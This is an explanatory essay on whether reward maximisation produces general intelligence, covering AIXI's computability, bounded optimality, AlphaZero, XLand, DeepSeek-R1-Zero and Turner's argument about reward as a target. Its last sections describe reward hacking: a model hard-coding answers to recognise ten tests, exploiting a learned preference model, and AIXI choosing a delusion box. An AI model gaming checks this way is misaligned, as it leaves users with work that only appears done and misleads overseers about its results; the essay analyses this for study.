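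AIXI is harder to compute than an agent that knows its environment because a computer can't calculate AIXI's probabilities exactly. To find the probability of the next observation, AIXI divides the weight of the programs that predict this observation by the weight of all programs that fit its history. Some programs take a very long time to produce output and some never do, so at any moment the calculation is missing part of both weights. Suppose that, among the programs that have produced output so far, those that predict the observation have a weight of 0.02 out of a total of 0.05, a probability of 40 per cent. A slow program that predicts something else may then raise the total to 0.08, which lowers the probability to 25 per cent, and another that predicts the observation may raise the probability again.

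Exact ties between actions add another level. To choose between two actions, a program can calculate their values to more and more decimal places. It will eventually detect any difference, but if the values are equal, it will go on calculating forever. Either action would do in a tie, but the program can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference. If the agent knows its environment, the program can treat the actions as tied until a difference appears. But AIXI's estimates can move up and down as they converge, so the action that looks better may keep changing.

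The agent can avoid this problem by accepting a small loss, ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent calculates each action's value to within 0.005 and takes the action with the higher estimate, which is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink as the agent gets older, so the agent gives up very little value.

A separate problem is that the original definition of AIXI counts reward only in futures that never end. AIXI's list includes environments that may stop responding, which amounts to the world ending. Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the world, while another earns 0.01 points and leads to an endless future without reward. The first has the higher expected reward, but the original AIXI takes the second. Leike and Hutter revise the formula to count every reward the agent receives. This also lowers the endless case by one level of uncomputability, because a program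 can add up rewards as they arrive but can't confirm that a future never ends without checking every later step.

Their headline result is that AIXI is not limit computable but a version within ε of optimal is, though their proofs are slightly narrower. For the original AIXI with an endless future, they prove that even the ε version is not limit computable, but only for a specially chosen universal Turing machine. In the other cases, they prove that exact optimality is beyond level 2 for some environments on AIXI's list, but for AIXI itself they prove only that it is not computable.

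That last proof works for every universal Turing machine. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. An environment could then contain a copy of that program and give no reward while the agent does what the copy would do, but 1 point per step forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say 0.001. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the reward it expects from its policy eventually falls below 0.001 per step. But the environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight is still at least 0.001. AIXI would therefore expect at least 0.001 per step from deviating. A maximiser would deviate, so the program does not calculate AIXI's choices.

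The same trap works against any computer program that does not act at random. For each such program, there is a computable environment in which it earns no reward and almost any other behaviour earns nearly all the available reward. So no real machine of this kind can do best in every computable environment.

A limit-computable agent is not necessarily practical either. Hutter had already warned that approximations to AIXI converge extremely slowly and are of no direct use.

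### Which sums can an agent learn to maximise?

An agent that has to learn about its environment needs enough data as well as enough computing time. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) ask which objectives an agent can learn from a finite amount of data. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") in their sense if an agent can use a limited number of samples to find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. While collecting samples, the agent can return to the starting state at any time, so no mistake is permanent.

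They prove that an objective is learnable if a finite number of steps is enough to determine its value to any chosen accuracy. More exactly, the condition is that for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two infinite histories with the same first $H$ steps have values within ε of each other.

Discounted sums meet this condition because distant steps carry little weight. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the first 44 steps determine the sum to within 1 per cent of its largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps.

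Average reward does not meet the condition, because no finite stretch of experience affects an average over an endless life. This alone doesn't prove that average reward is unlearnable, since Yang and colleagues show that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, using an artificial objective that fails it but is trivial to learn. A small example does prove it. An agent is in a room with two buttons. One opens a door to a place that gives 1 point of reward per step forever, and the other opens a door to a place that never gives any. Each press has a one-in-a-million chance of opening its door. After 1,000 presses the agent has almost certainly seen neither door open, so it can only guess which button is better, and a wrong guess leads to an average of 0. More presses would help, but for any fixed number of them, the doors can be made to open so rarely that the agent still has to guess.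 The environment has three states and two actions however rarely the doors open, so no sample limit based only on those numbers is enough.

With γ = 0.9 the problem disappears, because choosing the better button adds less than 0.0001 points out of a possible 10, so both buttons are nearly optimal. Discounting makes the objective learnable by giving almost no weight to rewards that take too long to discover.

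Average reward is still learnable in many environments if the amount of data can depend on the environment. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, use the diameter $D$, which is the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to get between. With a simulator that can start from any state, their algorithm needs a number of samples roughly proportional to

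$$\frac{SAD}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions, when ε is small. The agent need not know $D$ beforehand, because the algorithm estimates it. But nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough, and a diameter 1,000 times as large requires about 1,000 times as much. Without a simulator, the requirement for their algorithm grows with $D^2$. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since achieved the best possible dependence on $D$, also without prior knowledge of it.

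Even a learnable objective may take far too long to learn, since Yang and colleagues don't require the number of samples to be practical. Their general proof treats every possible history of $H$ steps as a separate state. With 20 states, 5 actions and 44 steps, there are $10^{88}$ histories. Ordinary discounted sums have much more efficient algorithms, but objectives that depend on the whole history may not.

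### Trying every short program

AIXI is incomputable, so Hutter (2000) describes a limited version called AIXI*tl* in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. It uses only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most time $t$ per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that these proofs show never overestimate their own reward. At every step it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

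Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits of time and length. It is computable, but there are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each step takes time of the order of

$$t \cdot 2^l$$

If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and each program takes a millionth of a second to run, one step takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

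The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. AIXI*tl* scores programs by the expected reward that can be proved for them, so it may reject an excellent chess program if there is no short proof of how well it plays. It also uses far more time than the agents it beats, on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per step against their $t$, and another agent given that much time might use it much better.

### The best program for a given machine

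Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, think the trouble lies in the definition of a perfect agent. The usual definition picks the best of all possible policies, whether or not any machine can carry it out:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V(f,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected score of policy $f$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. They propose to pick the best *program* from the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that a given machine $M$ can run:

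$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that earns the most expected long-term reward of any program its machine can run. Its reward depends on what the machine does at each moment, so time spent thinking counts against the program. A computable policy may be infeasible because the program that computes it gives the right answer too late. A chess program that searches every line of play would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time first.

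A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess, so bounded-optimal play is possible by definition, unlike perfect play. This does not show how to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

They do find the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A machine reads the address on a letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Take one of their numerical examples and suppose the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. The machine has three ways to read an address:

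| Method | Time needed | Average reward if it finishes | Chance of finishing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Careful | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The careful method gives the best answers, but the medium one earns the most reward, 0.25. Running the quick method first as a precaution and then the medium one earns the same amount, and no other combination earns more.

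If the agent works out how long to think about each letter, that also takes time, and it may be harder than reading the address. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs over all the letters they will ever sort. A program can include a rule for when to stop thinking, as long as the rule's benefit makes up for the time it takes.

Under bounded optimality, somebody else has to find the best program, and the definition does not count the work of finding it. Russell and Subramanian also offer a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. This is easier to achieve, though the factor might be large.

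### Reward or scarcity?

The behaviour claim depends partly on how much computing power the agent has, because some of the abilities that people associate with intelligence are useless to a maximiser with unlimited computing power. Hutter gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips. An agent with unlimited computing power and a map would compare them all. A rule of thumb, such as going to the nearest unvisited city, is useful only to an agent that can't do that.

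The same is true of abstraction, which here means treating different situations as the same. A kitchen robot with unlimited memory could store a separate action for every arrangement of every plate, but one with limited memory has to ignore some differences. Its reward determines which ones it can safely ignore. If it is rewarded for getting plates clean, it can ignore the pattern on a plate but not dried egg.

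An agent may need to learn because it doesn't know its environment or because its computing power is limited. AIXI has unlimited computing power but still has to learn which environment it is in. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess from the start, and had to learn which positions are good only because it could not search to the end of the game.

Hutter claims that AIXI lacks no important known property of intelligence except the computational aspects. That is a large omission if intelligence is, as McCarthy put it, the *computational* part of the ability to achieve goals. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Russell and Subramanian quote, called effectiveness in computation "one of the most important weapons of survival".

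Silver and colleagues partly allow for this, since they argue that an agent has to learn when its environment is too complex for its memory. But their argument needs a premise about the size of the machine as well as the richness of the environment. If the machine is too small, the best program may be as simple as the vacuum cleaner's three rules, and if it is large enough for the task, brute force is enough. Maximising reward requires abstraction and heuristics only when the machine is large enough to do much better than a few fixed rules but too small to work everything out.

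Nearly every real task is in that range, but the best program for a task may not be a general reasoner. The best mail sorter uses a single method and never deliberates. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. The best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer might be a collection of thousands of special tricks, each worth the memory it occupies but useless outside chess.

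## Do systems trained on reward become generally intelligent?

Training on reward is one way to search for the best program a machine can run. Designers choose a network and a reward, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to earn more reward. The learning claim is that this process should eventually produce general intelligence if the environment is rich enough. The evidence comes from earlier systems trained on games and later ones trained on language.

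### One reward, three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm. Its only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It started from random play and had the rules and a search method, but no human games.

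For any position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The program uses both to search through likely continuations before it moves. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. (A further term keeps the network's numbers small.) Suppose the network estimated 0.2 in a position from which it went on to win. The first term is then 0.64, and it shrinks as the estimate rises towards 1. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.4 and the search spent 70 per cent of its effort on it, the second term pushes the probability towards 0.7. The next search starts from better guesses, and over many games the effect of the final result reaches back to the opening moves.

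AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 specialised chips were generating its practice games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings.

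The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play shogi. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that reward can produce great skill, but weak evidence that it produces general intelligence.

Board games also have two advantages for this kind of learning that most environments lack. When a program plays itself, one side wins whenever the other loses, so even a beginner has successes to learn from. Its opponent is also always about as good as it is.

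### Agents trained on many tasks

DeepMind later tried to train a single network to do many different tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. The agent sees this world through a simulated camera and receives a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. It earns 1 point for every step on which the goal is met. Each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and may include other players with their own goals.

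Training on a fixed mixture of these tasks did not work, because a new agent earns no reward in most hard tasks and so learns nothing from them. The team therefore had a program choose tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and encouraged early agents to practise changing their surroundings. Without these two measures, the agents learned nothing useful. The team also trained five generations of agents in turn, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the one before.

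The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could have solved. This is a weak standard, because a single point out of 900 meets it. The team designed one set of tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, two games the agent had never played in training. The agent averaged 585 points on this set, at least 65 per cent of the maximum possible.

The agent had mixed success in unfamiliar situations. In one task it had to reach an upper floor without a ramp, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues note that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp or just moving things around because it did not know what to do. In another task it had to cross a chasm but walked straight into it. Its training worlds had contained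 nowhere to get trapped.

Earlier training did make new tasks much easier to learn. The team gave the agent another 30 minutes of practice on each of several hand-designed tasks and compared it with a new agent that had only this practice. The new agent scored 9 per cent of 900 points, a total no agent could quite reach, and usually earned nothing. The experienced agent scored 39 per cent before the extra practice and 77 per cent after it.

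A second DeepMind project trained agents to adapt without further training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the agent, called AdA, attempts the same task several times and remembers its earlier attempts. The tasks have hidden rules, such as which two objects combine into a third when they touch, so an agent that experiments on its first attempt can do better on its next. AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, and a program again chose tasks at the edge of its ability.

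AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80 per cent of new test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players did, though the players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

The experiments support the view that a richer environment produces more general abilities. An agent with 25 billion tasks to practise on adapted better than an identical one with 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. But the experiments don't test the pebble argument, which relies on a single simple reward. The XLand agents had a different reward in each game, and a program put the games in a helpful order. This setup is closer to the Legg-Hutter idea of succeeding at many goals, although all the games took place in one small world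 of coloured blocks.

### Learning from checkable answers

Language models first learn by imitation. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of mostly human text. The resulting base model can continue any text but does not reliably solve problems. Researchers can then train it further on reward. For example, the model answers a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

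A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer $i$ receives a score, its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely.

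Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this method to a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer in a simple format, and gave it no worked examples to imitate between pretraining and reinforcement learning. During training, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, well above the average human entrant's score. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7 per cent.

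The model also began writing much longer solutions, up to thousands of tokens, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Nobody had rewarded checking or length. They became more common because they led to correct answers, much as Silver and his co-authors said in 2021 that abilities would arise in the service of reward.

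However, the improvement was uneven. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 46.6 per cent, while the final DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from worked examples and human preferences, scored 83.3 per cent. In the mathematics competition, the final model scored 79.8 per cent, only slightly better than R1-Zero. Rewarding correct answers did not directly encourage readable writing, and readability apparently did not emerge as a by-product.

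The method also depends on checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever they can, because the check takes little compute and always gives the same result. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, so developers train a second network to predict what people would prefer, and the model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

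### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

It is unclear whether reward taught R1-Zero to reason or only to use more reliably what it had learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

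Suppose a test has two problems, and training on reward changes a model's chances like this:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 10% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model do far better on its first attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, no matter how many times it tries.

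Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

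Lucky guesses could explain such results, so the team read solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. The base model also gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though the team tested this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's range. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend that range.

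One reason is the way the advantage is calculated. If all 8 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem with each answer will get all 8 wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, so training on reward rarely teaches it anything about the problems it most needs to learn.

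Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same with ordinary training. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. They then tried a different method. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models. Imitating a few solutions seems to have helped reinforcement learning extend the range of problems the models could solve.

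Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training on reward enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues had left that possibility open. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their own training runs limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, so their results are a poor guide to what much larger models can learn from much longer training.

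Treating pass@256 as the limit of a model's abilities is also a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. Whether an ability is "already present" is therefore a matter of degree, and here it means that a correct answer is likely to turn up in a few hundred attempts. That answer is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 256 is right. Becoming more reliable is also a form of learning, as when a student goes from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it every time.

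Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never succeed. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time. For practical purposes the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step some of the time. Yue and colleagues' results are as consistent with this account as with the pessimistic one, because their problems were short enough for the base model to solve by chance.

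Roitblat's objection that reward can only select among available alternatives therefore holds for a single round of this training, which can reinforce only answers the model has produced. Many rounds need not be limited in the same way, because each round changes which answers the model is likely to produce next. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish in this way, though its search also gave it better moves to learn from.

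Researchers have not solved the underlying difficulties. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026) still described two fundamental limits: the reward does not show which steps of a solution were good, and a model that never succeeds does not learn. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later repairs, training also reinforces the mistake. *STRIDE* (2026) adds that rewarding only the final answer may favour responses whose parts work well but that lack a coherent overall plan.

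### Why long tasks are harder to learn

Answering a maths question, playing an XLand game and playing a chess match are all short tasks compared with building a corporation. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would be enough to extend the same methods to longer tasks. They used simulated robots that had to rearrange many cubes, solve button puzzles, or walk through a giant maze.

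Their agents learned from fixed recordings of other behaviour, so they didn't need to explore. The team provided up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount, and checked that the same kind of data was enough for easier versions. None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest one, with the cubes. Their scores often stopped improving well below the maximum, however much data they had, and a network 35 times larger did not fix this.

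Park and colleagues blame the way these methods usually learn values. Following the Bellman equation, the methods estimate the value of each state from the estimated value of the next. An error in the last estimate therefore affects every earlier one.

To test this explanation, they built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states and two buttons. The correct button moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until the lock opens. In the first state, the correct button is worth only 1 point more than the wrong one. If a lock has 512 states and each link in the chain adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the error at the start is about 51 points, easily enough to hide the 1-point difference.

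The remedy is to use fewer links. Instead of looking one step ahead, the agent adds up the recorded rewards for $n$ steps before it relies on an estimate:

$$V(s_t) \approx R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With $n=64$, the 512 states need 8 links, and the same errors add up to 0.8 points. In the experiment, agents that looked 64 steps ahead had much smaller errors than agents that looked one step ahead, and performed better on long locks.

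This change affects only how the agent estimates the sum of rewards, so distant rewards keep the same weight, whereas a lower discount factor would reduce it. Park and colleagues also shortened the problem of choosing actions by having one part of the agent choose a nearby subgoal and another work out how to reach it. SHARSA, a method that did both, was the only one to make reasonable progress on all four robot tasks, though it did not master them all.

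One of these shortcuts, adding up recorded rewards over $n$ steps, works well only if the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. Otherwise, the agent's estimates include the mistakes in that behaviour. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can even remove the information that identifies the best policy.

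The training that produced R1-Zero avoids chains of estimates by scoring a whole answer on its actual result, but this means it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A learner can either pass value estimates back step by step and accumulate errors, or wait for the final result and learn little about each step. Both problems grow with the length of the task. A billion examples were not enough to overcome them with standard methods, though this doesn't show that learning over very long horizons is impossible.

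### Does success after imitation count?

R1-Zero learned from a vast amount of human reasoning during pretraining. It is sometimes described as the product of pure reinforcement learning because nobody showed it worked solutions after that stage. Guo and colleagues themselves say that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it.

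Without pretraining, the model would almost certainly have learned nothing from the same reward. A new network produces random tokens. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens and a correct answer in the right format takes five, it has one chance in $10^{25}$ of earning its first point on each attempt. AlphaZero could learn from scratch because even random players sometimes win. The XLand agents could too, because a program gave them tasks easy enough for beginners. In each case, something other than the reward made early success likely enough to learn from.

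Defenders of the 2021 conjecture can reply that pretraining gives a language model its starting abilities, as evolution does for a newborn gazelle. This is a fair defence, but it limits what R1-Zero can prove, because evolution at least resembles reward maximisation, while pretraining is imitation of people who were already intelligent. R1-Zero therefore shows that reward can greatly improve a system that has learned from intelligent people, but not that reward could have supplied what those people knew.

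Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which Sutton presents "Welcome to the Era of Experience", his paper with Silver. Silver and Sutton argue that AI is moving beyond learning only from human data, towards systems that learn by acting and observing the results. Their case is strong where imitating humans would limit a system's performance, as it would have limited AlphaZero's. Yue and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own discouraging results, suggesting that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new experiences to learn from.

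A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that experience will be enough. Many valuable activities, such as running a school well, give feedback that is slow and hard to score. An agent could gather years of experience on one attempt and receive only a single ambiguous reward. Silver and Sutton could answer that the agent would also learn from everything it observes along the way, as the 2021 paper proposed. It would then gain much of its knowledge from prediction and use reward to decide how to apply it.

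### Does a trained system aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that even a highly successful system might not be trying to maximise its reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would give up the pizza to get the reward.

The argument starts from how training works. In policy-gradient methods, the family to which R1-Zero's algorithm belongs, each update to the network's numbers $\theta$ has roughly the form

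$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the advantage of what the agent did. The rest of the formula is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. A positive advantage therefore strengthens whatever led to the action, and a negative one weakens it. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or want it. A model that enjoys solving equations, so to speak, and a model that wants high marks would both give correct answers, and training would strengthen both.

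The XLand agents of 2021 never observed their reward, which only the training algorithm used. Stooke and colleagues found that the network's activity still represented whether the agent was in a rewarding state. But in XLand a state is rewarding exactly when the agent's goal is met, so this activity could equally represent that the goal is met. Evidence from ordinary training tasks can't distinguish between these interpretations, because meeting the goal and getting the reward almost always go together.

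One reply is that the argument covers only some algorithms. In a 2023 note, Turner restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan using an explicit model of the environment. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. AlphaZero seems to be an example. Before every move, it searches for positions with a high expected result, and the result is its reward. But it considers only legal moves in a simulated game. It would never plan to alter the program that records who won, because its model doesn't include that program.

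AdA is also a problem for Turner's argument. Unlike the earlier XLand agents, it receives its previous reward as an input and can use it to decide what to try next. An agent that has learned to repeat whatever raised its score on the last attempt is at least partly guided by reward. Bush and colleagues also found planning inside a network trained to play Sokoban, which makes it harder to assume that systems trained without a model do not pursue outcomes.

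Training can also favour seeking reward over doing the task whenever a model can get the reward without doing the task. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests. It could solve the problem, or it could write a program that recognises the ten tests and prints the expected answers. Both earn full reward, and the second may be easier. Learning this shortcut doesn't prove that the model values reward for its own sake. But if many tasks have such loopholes, a model that considers how the checker works will earn more reward than one that only tries to solve the problem, and training will strengthen that habit.

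Turner's argument is a convincing warning against assuming that a trained system must have reward as its goal, but it does not rule out that some will. Whether a system does depends on the algorithm, what the system can observe, and how often its training rewards it for exploiting the difference between the task and the score.

In either case, a trained system differs from the theory's ideal maximiser. AIXI would seek out a delusion box as soon as doing so maximised its expected return, even if it had never tried one. A trained network has learned behaviour that earned reward in the situations it met during training. It may ignore the box because it has never opened one, just as the XLand agent walked into the chasm because it had never been trapped. But if it opens a box during training and earns more reward, the next update will make it more likely to open another.
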